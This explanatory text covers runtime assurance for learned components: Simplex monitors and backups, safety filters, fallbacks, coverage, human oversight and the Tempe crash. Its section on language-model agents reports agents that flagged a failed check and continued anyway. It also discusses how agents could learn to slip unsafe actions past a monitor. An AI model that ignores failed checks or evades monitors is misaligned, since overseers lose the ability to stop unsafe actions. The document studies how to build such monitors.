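| Cases answered, most confident first | Errors if confidence is informative | Total cost | Errors if confidence is uninformative | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 800 | 20 | 1,200 | 80 | 4,200 |
| 600 | 6 | 700 | 60 | 3,400 |
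| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

If the component's confidence is informative, it should answer the 600 cases it is most confident about. It would get 14 of the next 200 wrong, and that 93% accuracy is below the threshold. If its confidence is uninformative, it should defer every case.

Chow's rule would lead to that choice if the component reported 90% confidence, its true success rate, in every answer. If it reported 99% every time, the rule would have it answer everything, at a cost of 5,000. Well-calibrated confidence thus prevents the costliest outcome, but the component is useful here only if its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Even some of the most accurate agents on Princeton's tracker do this poorly.

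### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses cases with known answers to turn a model's confidence into a guarantee. Suppose evaluators have 999 such cases that the developers did not use for training. They score each case as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. They then sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 980th as a cut-off. For a new case, the method lists every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

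If the new case comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The list will therefore contain the right answer at least 98% of the time. The component can act when the list has exactly one answer and abstain otherwise.

This guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model will produce long lists and seldom act. The guarantee also covers all cases together, so the error rate can be higher among the cases where the component acts. If 600 of 1,000 lists contain exactly one answer, all 20 expected misses could be among those 600, for an error rate of 3.3%. The guarantee can also hide poor results in rare conditions. If one case in 20 involves snow, the lists could contain the right answer 99% of the time in other weather and 80% of the time in snow, and still meet the 98% target.

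In a week of constant snow, one list in five would then miss the right answer. The guarantee would no longer apply because the new cases would not resemble the earlier ones. Chow's rule has the same weakness, since a model's confidence may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. Grosvenor and colleagues cite evidence that uncertainty estimates get worse when the data change, which is when an independent check matters most.

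### Restricting the operating conditions

A designer can instead keep the component out of conditions where it is likely to fail. An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions a system is designed and approved to work in. For an automated car, it may cover road types, speeds, weather and times of day.

Each restriction makes the system less useful, so designers have to weigh that loss against what the restriction prevents. In another invented example, customers want 1,000 hours of driving from an automated taxi service.

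| Conditions | Hours wanted | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 700 | 1 per 10,000 hours | 0.07 |
| Rain or darkness | 250 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 0.25 |
| Snow | 50 | 1 per 50 hours | 1.00 |

Excluding snow would cut 5% of the service and 76% of the failures, which is worthwhile if a failure is worse than losing 50 hours of service. Excluding rain and darkness as well would cut another 25% of the service, which is worthwhile only if a failure is worse than losing 1,000 hours. The operator should also consider what customers would do instead, since driving themselves through snow may be more dangerous than taking the taxi.

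A restriction can also make conditions easier without excluding them. If the car approaching the lorry slows to 20 metres per second, it needs only 25 metres to brake, and the latest safe moment moves from 0.96 to 3.25 seconds. On the wet road, where no safe moment existed before, the car would have 2 seconds. However, each journey takes 50% longer at the lower speed.

A factory could slow its conveyor belt to make a robot's task easier. With no delay, the robot model π0.5 set the bowl on an almost stationary plate 93.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% when the plate moved at 10 centimetres a second. The designer of a software agent could limit it to short tasks, since the models that Khanal and colleagues tested did much better on those. But someone would then have to divide up the longer tasks or do them by hand.

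A narrower domain makes it easier to test the system in all the conditions it will meet, but does not reduce the number of failure-free hours needed to demonstrate a given failure rate. The system must also detect when it is leaving its domain. Speed is easy to check, ice on the road is harder, and the definition of the domain may omit conditions nobody thought of, such as the colour of the leaves.

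Conditions can also worsen during a journey, so the approved limit needs a margin. Suppose the car waits up to 0.3 seconds for its planner and needs another 0.5 seconds to detect a failure and apply the brakes. At 30 metres per second on a dry road, it travels 24 metres in that time and another 56 while braking, or 80 in total. Allowing that speed only when visibility is at least 120 metres gives a factor of safety of 1.5. As with the steel rod, engineers can measure both distances, and the stopping distance changes smoothly with speed. But this margin doesn't help if the network fails to recognise a lorry in plain view.

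## Switching from a high-performance component to a simpler backup

Joe, the student with the sorting assignment, can improve his expected grade by keeping bubble sort as a backup for quick sort. If bubble sort and the check on quick sort's result always work and the list is short, he earns an A half the time and a B the rest. His grade then averages 3.5 points, half a point more than with bubble sort alone.

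The same arrangement lets a machine use a component that nobody has shown to be safe. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only needed to detect that the jet was about to crash, not that the pilot was unconscious.

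Engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*. A trusted monitor lets an unproven component act only while the monitor can still switch to a backup in time. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the unproven component can be a person, a conventional program or a neural network, and that engineers can change it without verifying the monitor again. But engineers still want some confidence in the unproven component itself.

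### The Simplex architecture

A well-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. It has a high-performance component, a backup and a monitor. At every time step, they do the following:

1. The high-performance component and the backup each receive the machine's current state, such as its position and speed, and send a command to the monitor.
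2. The monitor, which also receives the state, predicts where the high-performance component's command would take the machine by the next step.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from there, the monitor passes the command on to the machine. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command.

Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, but not the high-performance component. The backup can be simple because it only has to meet the safety requirements. The University of Illinois slides give the example of power steering. Power assistance makes steering easy, but a driver must still be able to steer without it, so the car keeps a mechanical link to the wheels.

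### The recoverable region

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the machine is still in the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the backup can keep it safe. If the monitor waits until the machine is about to break a safety rule, the backup may be unable to help. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time.

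Phan, Grosu and colleagues work this out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* for a small simulated rover that must stay at least 0.2 metres from obstacles. Its backup first brakes as hard as possible, at 1.6 m/s², which stops the rover within 0.2 metres from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second. At top speed, the rover is in the recoverable region if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away, including 1 centimetre to allow for gaps between its sensors.

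Suppose the rover is driving at top speed straight towards an obstacle 0.5 metres away, and the monitor checks a command every tenth of a second. The neural network proposes keeping the same speed, which would leave the rover 0.42 metres away at the next step, so the monitor allows it. The network then proposes the same speed again, which would leave the rover 0.34 metres away, outside the recoverable region. The monitor rejects this command and the backup brakes, stopping the rover 0.22 metres from the obstacle. If the monitor had waited one more step, the rover would have stopped 0.14 metres away and broken the rule.

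A weaker backup has to take over from the high-performance component earlier. If the rover could brake only half as hard, it would need 0.4 metres to stop, and the backup would have to take over at 0.61 metres instead of 0.41. In a field with many obstacles, the backup might be in control most of the time.

### Why one simple backup can beat several complex versions

A team with a fixed budget could instead build several complex versions of a component and let them vote, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Or it could spend everything on one version. Sha's argument, which he published in 2001, starts from three postulates about software. More complex programs have more bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. These lie behind the slides' rough model of failure rates, whose formula is

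R = exp(−kCt/E)

where R is the probability of surviving to time t without a failure, C is the component's complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. If a team splits its effort equally among three versions, each version fails three times as often.

Suppose that the complex component is the slides' ten-year one, and every design has the same total budget, split equally among its parts. The formula then gives these results:

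| Design | Chance of surviving 1 year | Chance of surviving 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| One complex version | 90% | 22% |
| Three complex versions, of which two must work | 83% | 0.04% |
| One complex version and a backup a tenth as complex | 99.6% | 75% |

A larger budget would not make the voting design reliable over the long term. If each of the three versions had the full budget, the design would have a 97% chance of surviving the first year but only a 13% chance of surviving fifteen years. After about seven years, each version is more likely than not to have failed, so a majority of them probably have too.

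However, this comparison favours the backup, because it assumes a perfect monitor that uses none of the budget. With an equally perfect judge to pick out a working version, three complex versions would have a 98.3% chance of surviving the first year. A real monitor uses part of the budget and can fail. If it takes a third of the budget and is as simple as the backup, the backup design's chance of surviving the first year falls from 99.6% to 98.5%. If the monitor is as complex as the main component, the chance is 93%, little better than one complex version alone. Both the monitor and the backup therefore have to be simple. All these figures assume that the parts fail independently.

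### Returning control to the high-performance component

In early versions of Simplex, once the backup took over, it stayed in control until someone switched the high-performance component back on. Returning control automatically restores the better performance, but if the monitor returns it too early, control may pass back and forth repeatedly. When Phan and colleagues' rover is moving at top speed, the backup takes over 0.41 metres from an obstacle, but the network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. For another system, they simulated the network's next ten steps and returned control if none of them would trigger another handover.

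*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed waiting time before the learned controller can take over again from the backup. The delivery robot in the study had to stay within a metre of its planned path along a pavement. The learned controller could drive at up to one metre per second, while the backup used a simple steering rule and half that speed. The researchers simulated the backup from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. From the states they accepted as recoverable, the backup needed up to 12.45 seconds to settle the robot on the path, so they made the learned controller wait that long after every handover.

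This caution removed the learned controller's speed advantage on a simulated track with sharp corners. The learned controller alone averaged 0.73 metres per second but strayed up to 1.38 metres from the path. With the backup, the robot stayed within 0.71 metres of the path but averaged only 0.49 metres per second, the same as the backup alone. On a gently curving track, the combined system was 9% faster than the backup alone. A designer should therefore compare a combined system with its backup as well as with its high-performance component.

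Jäger and colleagues also tested a learned controller whose training they had cut short. On the track with corners, it strayed up to 2.75 metres without the backup and 0.94 metres with it. The distance with the backup was within the one-metre limit, but earlier simulations had predicted at most 0.68 metres. The researchers attribute the difference to sharp turns that the simulations did not cover. Simulations used to map a recoverable region can miss cases, as can tests of a component.

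Phan and colleagues also used the time after a handover to retrain the network. While the backup drove the rover, the network kept proposing commands, and the program simulated where each would have led. It penalised the network for unrecoverable commands without carrying them out. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. In tests without the backup from 1,000 starting points, retraining reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable choice from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. All the runs used the same arrangement of obstacles, so the network may have improved less for unfamiliar arrangements.

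The penalties were essential in another simulation, where networks learned to balance a pole. When the researchers replaced every unrecoverable command during training with a safe one and trained the networks on the replacement, the networks made unrecoverable choices in all 1,000 test runs. Networks that received penalties for such commands made none. A component trained with a guard may therefore come to depend on the guard unless it also learns which of its own choices were dangerous.

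### Checking an unproven backup during operation

Simplex requires a verified backup, which can be hard to build for a complicated machine. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* (Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues) avoids this requirement by checking the backup's plans while the machine is running. At each step, the high-performance component proposes a command, and the backup proposes further commands meant to keep the machine safe afterwards. The monitor simulates the full sequence, starting with the high-performance component's command. If the sequence is safe, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine follows the last sequence that passed.

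The machine must start with one safe plan, such as staying still. After that, it always has a safe plan stored, because the monitor replaces it only with one that has passed the check. This holds even if both the high-performance component and the backup are faulty, as long as the monitor works correctly and has an accurate model of the machine and its surroundings.

Sheikhi and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks developed to avoid collisions between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor enforcing a minimum distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the monitored system kept the aircraft just over 1,500 feet apart.

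The monitor might not finish its simulations before its deadline. The system made a decision every two seconds, and a laptop ran the simulation about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. In two seconds, one processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could look only about seven seconds ahead, while an aircraft needed nearly two minutes to cross the circle. If the monitor ran out of time, the aircraft would stay safe by following their stored plans, but they might make little progress towards their destinations.

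Switching every machine to its backup at once can also stop progress. When Sheikhi and colleagues simulated 13 robots crossing a circle, the system kept sending all of them back to avoid a few possible collisions, and none reached its target. When the monitor switched only as many robots as necessary, 94% reached their targets. With 16 robots, the figure fell to 59%.

### Changing a command instead of replacing the controller

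A sudden switch to a backup can be disruptive, especially for a person at the controls. A *safety filter* changes the command only as much as it needs to. Some filters search for the safe command closest to the original one. Others blend the original with the backup's command:

command = (1 − w) × original + w × backup

Here w is the backup's share of control. It is close to 0 when the machine is far from the edge of the recoverable region, and rises to 1 at the edge. Suppose w = exp(−h/2), where h is the number of seconds left before the machine reaches the edge. With ten seconds left, the backup has less than 1% of control, and with two seconds left it has 37%.

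In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a blending filter on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out new control software. They completed 14 test points in five flights in September 2024. A human pilot flew the jet and tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The filter's backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

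The filter kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and on the permitted side of a virtual boundary. In one ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed several limits and never crossed the boundary or the altitude floor, but the jet briefly exceeded its 4 g acceleration limit by a fraction of a g. The filter had kept its own commands within that limit, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than the filter's simplified model predicted. Allowing for this would have required an additional margin.

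Blending also made the jet bob up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, because control shifted rapidly between the pilot and the backup. The researchers could have reduced this by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority there.

These flights are good evidence that a filter can work on a real jet under deliberate attack, but weak evidence of how often it would fail. Even if all 14 test points had been independent and free of violations, the true failure rate could have been as high as 19% at 95% confidence. None of the flights tested the filter with an AI pilot, which might make different mistakes than a person would. Singletary also runs a company that develops such safety systems.

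### Cold, warm and hot backups

How quickly a backup can take over depends partly on what it is doing beforehand. A *cold* backup is switched off and must start up first. A *hot* backup always runs at full speed, so it can take over almost at once, but it uses as much computing power as it would in control. A *warm* backup runs at a reduced rate until it has to take over, as a compromise between the two.

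*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) measured the benefit of keeping a backup planner warm on board a car that sends its route planning to a remote server. On average, the backup planner took 95.76 milliseconds to start from an inactive state and 53.69 milliseconds to go from warm to full speed. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 1.3 metres in the 42 milliseconds saved. A designer would still need the worst-case times, not the averages, to calculate the latest safe moment to hand over.

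Dehler and colleagues keep the backup, a local planner, inactive until the car may need it. In their simulations, the car responded to a hazard within 0.45 seconds in 99% of cases using the remote planner, and within 0.32 seconds using the local one. The car warms up the local planner when the distance to another vehicle is too short for the slower response but still long enough for switching to the local planner. If the distance becomes too short even for that, the car switches planners and brakes.

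In eight drives on real roads, the car switched to its backup, the local planner, ten times. Six of those switches came after a warm-up stage, but in the other four the situation became dangerous so suddenly that the car skipped it. On seven other occasions, the danger passed during the warm-up stage without a switch. Because the backup may not be warm when it is needed, a designer would have to base the car's safety margin on the slower switching time or keep the backup warm throughout the drive.

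### The landing example with a monitor

The drone that has lost a motor can also use a monitor. Its fast selector makes an unsafe choice in 1% of emergencies and a good one in 97%. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the unsafe choices but also wrongly rejects 3% of the good ones. The drone opens its parachute whenever the monitor rejects a site. The fast selector and the monitor must both finish within the 2-second deadline.

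The monitor cuts unsafe landings from 1% to 0.1%. Parachute descents rise to 5.81%, made up of 2% with no answer from the selector, 0.9% with an unsafe choice that the monitor caught, and 2.91% with a good choice that it rejected. If an unsafe landing costs U and a parachute descent costs D, the expected loss is

fast with monitor: 0.001U + 0.0581D

| Option | Unsafe landings per 1,000 emergencies | Parachute descents per 1,000 emergencies | Best if an unsafe landing costs |
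|---|---|---|---|
| Fast selector alone | 10 | 20 | under 4 descents |
| Fast selector with monitor | 1 | 58 | 4 to 102 descents |
| Slow selector alone | 0.1 | 150 | 102 to 8,500 descents |
| Parachute at once | 0 | 1,000 | over 8,500 descents |

The monitor also reduces the fast selector's rate of unsafe landings to exactly the hard limit of one per 1,000 emergencies. If the monitor caught 89% of unsafe choices instead of 90%, the combination would exceed the limit.

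The range in which the combination is best depends heavily on the monitor's two error rates:

| Unsafe choices caught | Good choices wrongly rejected | Combination best if an unsafe landing costs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 7 to 20 descents |
| 90% | 10% | 12 to 27 descents |
| 90% | 3% | 4 to 102 descents |
| 99% | 3% | 4 to 9,400 descents |

With a monitor that catches 99% of unsafe choices, there is no reason to use the slow selector alone. The combination would have the same rate of unsafe landings and fewer than half as many parachute descents.

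The slow selector could still be useful as a hot backup, running alongside the fast one so that the drone can use its answer whenever the fast selector gives none or the monitor rejects its choice. The drone then needs the parachute only if the slow selector is late. If that happens in 15% of these cases, as it does overall, and the monitor catches 90% of unsafe choices, parachute descents fall from 58 to about 9 per 1,000 emergencies, while unsafe landings stay at about one. This arrangement is better than the fast selector alone however the two outcomes are weighted, and better than the slow selector alone unless an unsafe landing is more than about 156 times as bad as a descent. But the drone has to run both selectors, and an emergency that makes the fast selector fail may well slow down the other one.

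### Applying the pattern to language-model agents

In 2026, Grosvenor and colleagues described a design in which an independent monitor keeps a learned component within hard limits. The same design could apply to an agent built on a language model. The agent proposes an action, such as running a command or making a payment, and a separate program allows or blocks it. The backup might leave the decision to a person, restrict the agent to reading files, or restore an earlier copy of the data.

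Switching to a backup works well when the limit that triggers the switch is easy to calculate. Suppose a customer-service agent may pay at most $5,000 in refunds a day. A guard can add each proposed refund to the day's total and, if the total would exceed the limit, send that refund to a person. Engineers can test such a guard thoroughly, but it guarantees only the limit, so the agent could still pay up to $5,000 a day to the wrong people.

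The guard must also be outside the agent's control. In Peng and colleagues' industrial data tasks, agents often correctly reported that a check had failed and then carried on anyway. Instructing an agent to stop when a check fails is therefore a poor substitute for a separate program that stops it.

Agents that take many actions are sensitive to false alarms. If a monitor wrongly rejects 3% of good actions, independently of one another, a task of 50 actions has a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. If every rejection ended the task, the agent would rarely finish. Designers therefore need a way to return control to the agent, for example by letting it propose a different action. However, this also gives the agent more chances to get an unsafe action past the monitor.

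A more basic objection is that many tasks have no safe backup. A rover can stop, but an agent that stops halfway through reorganising a database may leave it unusable. Sheikhi and colleagues' method suggests a partial answer. The monitor could allow each change only after checking, on a copy of the database, that a stored procedure would undo it. This needs an accurate copy, which is often possible for software. But nobody can reliably simulate how a customer will react to an email, and the agent can't take the email back once the customer has read it.

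Phan and colleagues faced a similar problem with a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. The device can't remove insulin after giving too much, so its backup can only switch off the pump. This backup works because the monitor uses a model of the patient to predict whether the next dose would eventually lower the patient's blood sugar too far. For an agent whose actions have less predictable effects, the equivalent would be to get a person's approval before doing anything irreversible, which could be too slow under a tight deadline.

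Many tasks also have no clear boundary between safe and unsafe actions. A program can calculate a rover's stopping distance, but no formula can determine whether a report reveals a trade secret or code contains a subtle security flaw. Like a guard that has to recognise pedestrians, the monitor may then have to be a learned model, in this case another language model. It could still catch many errors, but it might be almost as complex as the agent, which by Sha's model would remove much of the benefit of a simple backup.

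Retraining is also riskier when the monitor is another language model. The rover's network could score well only by staying in the recoverable region, so learning to satisfy the monitor also made it safer. An agent trained on another language model's verdicts might instead learn to take unsafe actions that the monitor fails to recognise.

A designer can still measure how well an imperfect monitor works, as in the landing example. If the monitor catches about 30 unsafe actions in a row, the designer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of actions like those in the test. But an agent with a wide range of tasks will also find ways to do harm that the test did not include.

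## How fallbacks fail, including human ones

Joe's backup helped because his check on quick sort never missed a mistake. Real monitors miss some mistakes, and real backups sometimes fail when they take over. Some software engineers call backups *fallbacks* and distrust them so much that they almost never build them.

### Coverage

Let Rm be the probability that the main component works, Rb the probability that the backup works once it has taken over, and c the *coverage*, the share of the main component's failures that the system detects and hands over successfully. The system succeeds if the main component works, or if it fails, the handover succeeds and the backup then works:

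R = Rm + (1 − Rm) × c × Rb

Suppose the main component works 99% of the time, so that on its own it would fail 10 times in 1,000 uses.

| Coverage | Backup works | System failures per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 1.09 |
| 90% | 99.99% | 1.00 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 99% | 5.05 |
| 50% | 100% | 5.00 |

At 90% coverage, switching to a backup that fails a hundred times less often removes only 8% of the remaining failures. Keeping the same backup and raising coverage to 99% removes 82% of them. At 50% coverage, even a perfect backup prevents only half of the original failures.

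Engineers should measure Rb in the cases where the main component fails, because those cases may be harder than average. A backup that works in 99% of ordinary conditions may do much worse in the fog that made the main component fail.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the monitor wrongly rejects a share f of good results, the backup has to handle those cases too, which lowers R by Rm × f × (1 − Rb). With 90% coverage and 3% false alarms, the backup in this example must work at least 77% of the time, or the system would be more reliable without it.

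### When one cause disables both the component and the monitor

The drone's monitor caught 90% of the fast selector's unsafe choices. Suppose the monitor and the selector share a camera that low sun sometimes blinds. If four in nine unsafe choices happen in glare and the monitor misses all of those, it catches 90% of the rest, or 50% overall. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, because one cause disables or misleads several components at once.

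| | Monitor catches 90% | Monitor catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe landings per 1,000 emergencies | 1 | 5 |
| Parachute descents per 1,000 emergencies | 58 | 54 |
| Selector with monitor is best if an unsafe landing costs | 4 to 102 descents | 7 to 20 descents |

An operator who considers an unsafe landing 50 times as bad as a parachute descent should use the monitored selector in the first case and the slow selector in the second. The change would be easy to miss because parachute descents would become slightly rarer, and a monitor tested only in good light would still have a record of catching 90%.

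If a share b of the main component's failures also disables the monitor, coverage cannot exceed 1 − b. In glare this bad, an otherwise perfect monitor would catch only 56% of unsafe choices. Giving the monitor its own sensor, such as a laser rangefinder, would therefore help more than improving its software.

Components with separate sensors can still fail together if they share a power supply, a software update or training data. Two networks trained on the same pictures may both fail to recognise an overturned lorry, and shared errors also weaken voting among models. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs independent copies of its infrastructure services in separate groups of data centres, and it avoids changing more than one group at a time because any change could cause a failure. The designer of an AI system could likewise avoid updating the main model and its monitor on the same day.

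### Silent errors, idle backups and false alarms

A monitor can easily detect that a component has crashed or stopped responding, but a plausible wrong answer is much harder to detect. Even with ordinary networked computers, engineers cannot always know whether something has failed, according to AWS's *Challenges with distributed systems*. A language model that invents a refund rule may word it as fluently as a real one. To catch the error, a monitor needs an independent source to check the answer against, such as the company's written policy.

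Backups can fail silently too. Suppose a backup develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average. If engineers test it once a year, the average fault stays hidden for about six months, so the backup is out of order about 5% of the time. Weekly tests would reduce this to about 0.1%. But a test can find only the faults that its conditions trigger, so a backup that starts in a quiet workshop may still fail during an emergency.

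A reliable backup can also hide faults in the main component. If the backup corrects every failure without anyone noticing, nobody repairs the cause, and the system comes to depend on a component that its designers expected to use rarely. Recording every handover to the backup and investigating any increase would reveal the problem.

False alarms can lead operators to disable a monitor. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches all of these but also wrongly stops one safe action in 100. About 99% of its alarms will then be false. Operators who check these alarms all day may start approving everything, raise the alarm threshold or switch the monitor off. A monitor catches nothing once it is off, so one that catches 80% of dangerous actions and stays on is better than one that caught 99% in testing but gets switched off.

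### Amazon's argument against fallbacks

In AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson explains why the company uses failover and retries but almost never fallbacks. He distinguishes a fallback, which uses a different mechanism to achieve the same result, from *failover*, which tries another copy of the same mechanism.

His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon had started showing delivery times for every product on its website. The database that held these times could not handle so many requests, so each web server had a cache that kept copies of the data. If a cache failed, its web server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and every web server queried the database at once. The database locked up, and the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses used the same database,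 so they stopped work worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see delivery times.

A cache can also make such a surge more likely. AWS describes how teams shrink the database behind a successful cache because the database now receives fewer requests. If the cache handles 95% of requests, losing it multiplies the database's load by twenty. People can face the same surge. Suppose an AI agent receives 10,000 customer requests a day and passes 2% of them to staff. The company might employ only enough people to handle those 200, but if the agent fails for a day, all 10,000 will go to them.

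Gabrielson says engineers rarely find such problems beforehand because a realistic test would have to reproduce the overload or shortage that triggers the fallback, often on many machines at once. Simulating the failure of a single cache would not have revealed the danger in 2001. The fallback may also go unused for years, and by then the engineers who wrote it will have forgotten how it works. He therefore prefers to put the effort into making the main component more reliable. The coverage formula supports this preference when coverage is weak, because halving the main component's failures halves the system's failures, while improving the backup may hardly change them.

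He also asks why engineers don't use the fallback all the time if it is more dependable. This is a good objection to Amazon's old design, in which the fallback put more load on the database than the normal system did. It is weaker against the Simplex architecture, because bubble sort is a sensible backup for quick sort even though it is too slow to use every time.

The essay draws on long experience at one company but gives no failure rates for systems with and without fallbacks. Engineers remember and investigate a fallback that takes down a website, while one that works may go almost unnoticed. The outage is therefore good evidence that fallbacks can do great harm, but not of how often they do more harm than good.

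Part of the advice also depends on being able to stop. A web service can return an error and let the program that called it try again, but a drone with a failed motor would keep falling while it waited. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, add that a robot's failure may damage something or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan. Such a robot needs a way to recover, stop safely or get help. Gabrielson accepts a similar need outside computing, such as when airport staff write flight information on whiteboards because the display screens have failed.

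Other parts of his advice suit physical systems well. Amazon sends servers their security credentials before they need them, and the credentials stay valid for hours, so the servers keep working if the delivery system breaks. The stored safe plans in the black-box version of Simplex have the same advantage, because the aircraft already has its next manoeuvre when its controller fails.

When a fallback is essential, Gabrielson recommends using it as often as possible in normal operation. A service can run both mechanisms continuously and choose at random between their answers. A delivery robot could drive on its backup controller for part of each day, in both easy and hard conditions. Routine use is impractical for a parachute, so engineers would have to test it on separate flights.

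### When an AI component with a fallback is no worse than the existing process

Many organisations plan to add AI to work that people or conventional tools already do. A *gate* checks each AI result and accepts or rejects it, and rejected cases go to a fallback. Tan proves a result about when this arrangement is at least as likely to produce acceptable work as the existing process. Several conditions have to hold:

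- The same kind of task recurs, so that it makes sense to speak of error rates.
- Each result either meets the requirement or does not, and producing no result counts as a failure.
- The gate accepts at least some results, and every rejected case goes to the fallback.
- On the rejected cases, the fallback succeeds as often as the existing process would have.

The last condition makes the two processes equally good on rejected cases, so only the accepted ones affect the comparison. Let a be the share of cases that the gate accepts, and q the existing process's error rate on those same cases. Let η (eta) be the share of accepted AI results that break the written specification, and γ (gamma) the share that satisfy it but still fail to meet the real need. Then

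improvement in success rate ≥ a × (q − η − γ)

The improvement may be larger than this because some results that break the written specification may still meet the real need. Tan calls *a* "coverage", as in a risk-coverage curve.

q must refer to the accepted cases. Suppose staff make errors in 5% of inspection reports overall, but in only 1% of the easy ones. An AI system writes the reports, and a gate accepts 60% of them, mostly easy ones. Of the accepted reports, 0.5% break the specification and another 1% satisfy it but mislead the reader. The AI's error rate of at most 1.5% looks much better than the staff's 5%, but using the AI could produce up to three more bad reports per 1,000 than having staff write them all. If staff also made errors in 5% of the accepted reports, using the AI would produce at least 21 fewer.

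The result is strongest when a program can correctly check every part of the specification and the specification fully captures the real need. Both η and γ are then zero, and the new process is no worse however unreliable the AI is. An unreliable AI would just have more of its work rejected. But Tan stresses that approving a specification does not prove it is complete.

The condition on the fallback is also hard to meet when the fallback is a person. Someone who has seen the AI's rejected draft may repeat its mistakes, and asking them to work without seeing it reduces this risk but does not guarantee that it is gone. The fallback can also miss a run-time deadline. If a task is due in an hour and the AI and gate take 15 minutes to produce and reject a result, an existing process that needs 50 minutes will finish late and fail the condition, even if its work is as good as before.

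### People as monitors and backups

Designers often rely on a person to notice a failure and take over. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed research on how well people monitor machines and concluded that they do it very poorly. Paying too little attention to a machine one is supposed to monitor is called *automation complacency*, and researchers have found it in air traffic control, simulated industrial plants, and accidents involving aircraft and ships.

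Complacency gets worse as the machine improves, because people are less likely to notice failures that seldom happen. In the formula, c therefore tends to fall as Rm rises. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, leaving 2% of tasks with an uncorrected error. If the agent's error rate fell to 1% and the reviewer then caught only half the errors, 0.5% of tasks would have an uncorrected error. The agent's error rate would have fallen tenfold, but the pair's only fourfold. An organisation can measure a reviewer's coverage by planting known errors in the work, which also gives the reviewer regular practice at finding them.

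Even an attentive person needs time to take over. UN Regulation 157 (United Nations, 2020) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive cars on motorway-type roads. When a system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over and switches off any on-board display the driver was using for something else. If the driver does not respond, the system stops the car, normally waiting at least ten seconds after the prompt before it begins. A 2023 amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*), at which a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

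Ten seconds may be enough for the driver to take over before an expected motorway exit, but it is far too long when the car detects a stationary lorry 100 metres ahead. The regulation therefore requires the system to deal with sudden dangers itself, even while it is waiting for the driver.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to prevent a collision if the software could not. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

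| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions at each change |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision but holds back from braking for one second |
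| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The software never identified the woman as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians. The error was silent, as the system reported no fault in its sensors or software during the trip.

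Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the danger or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to reduce the impact. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the car's speed to about 18 mph. This assumes full braking force immediately, so the real reduction would have been smaller.

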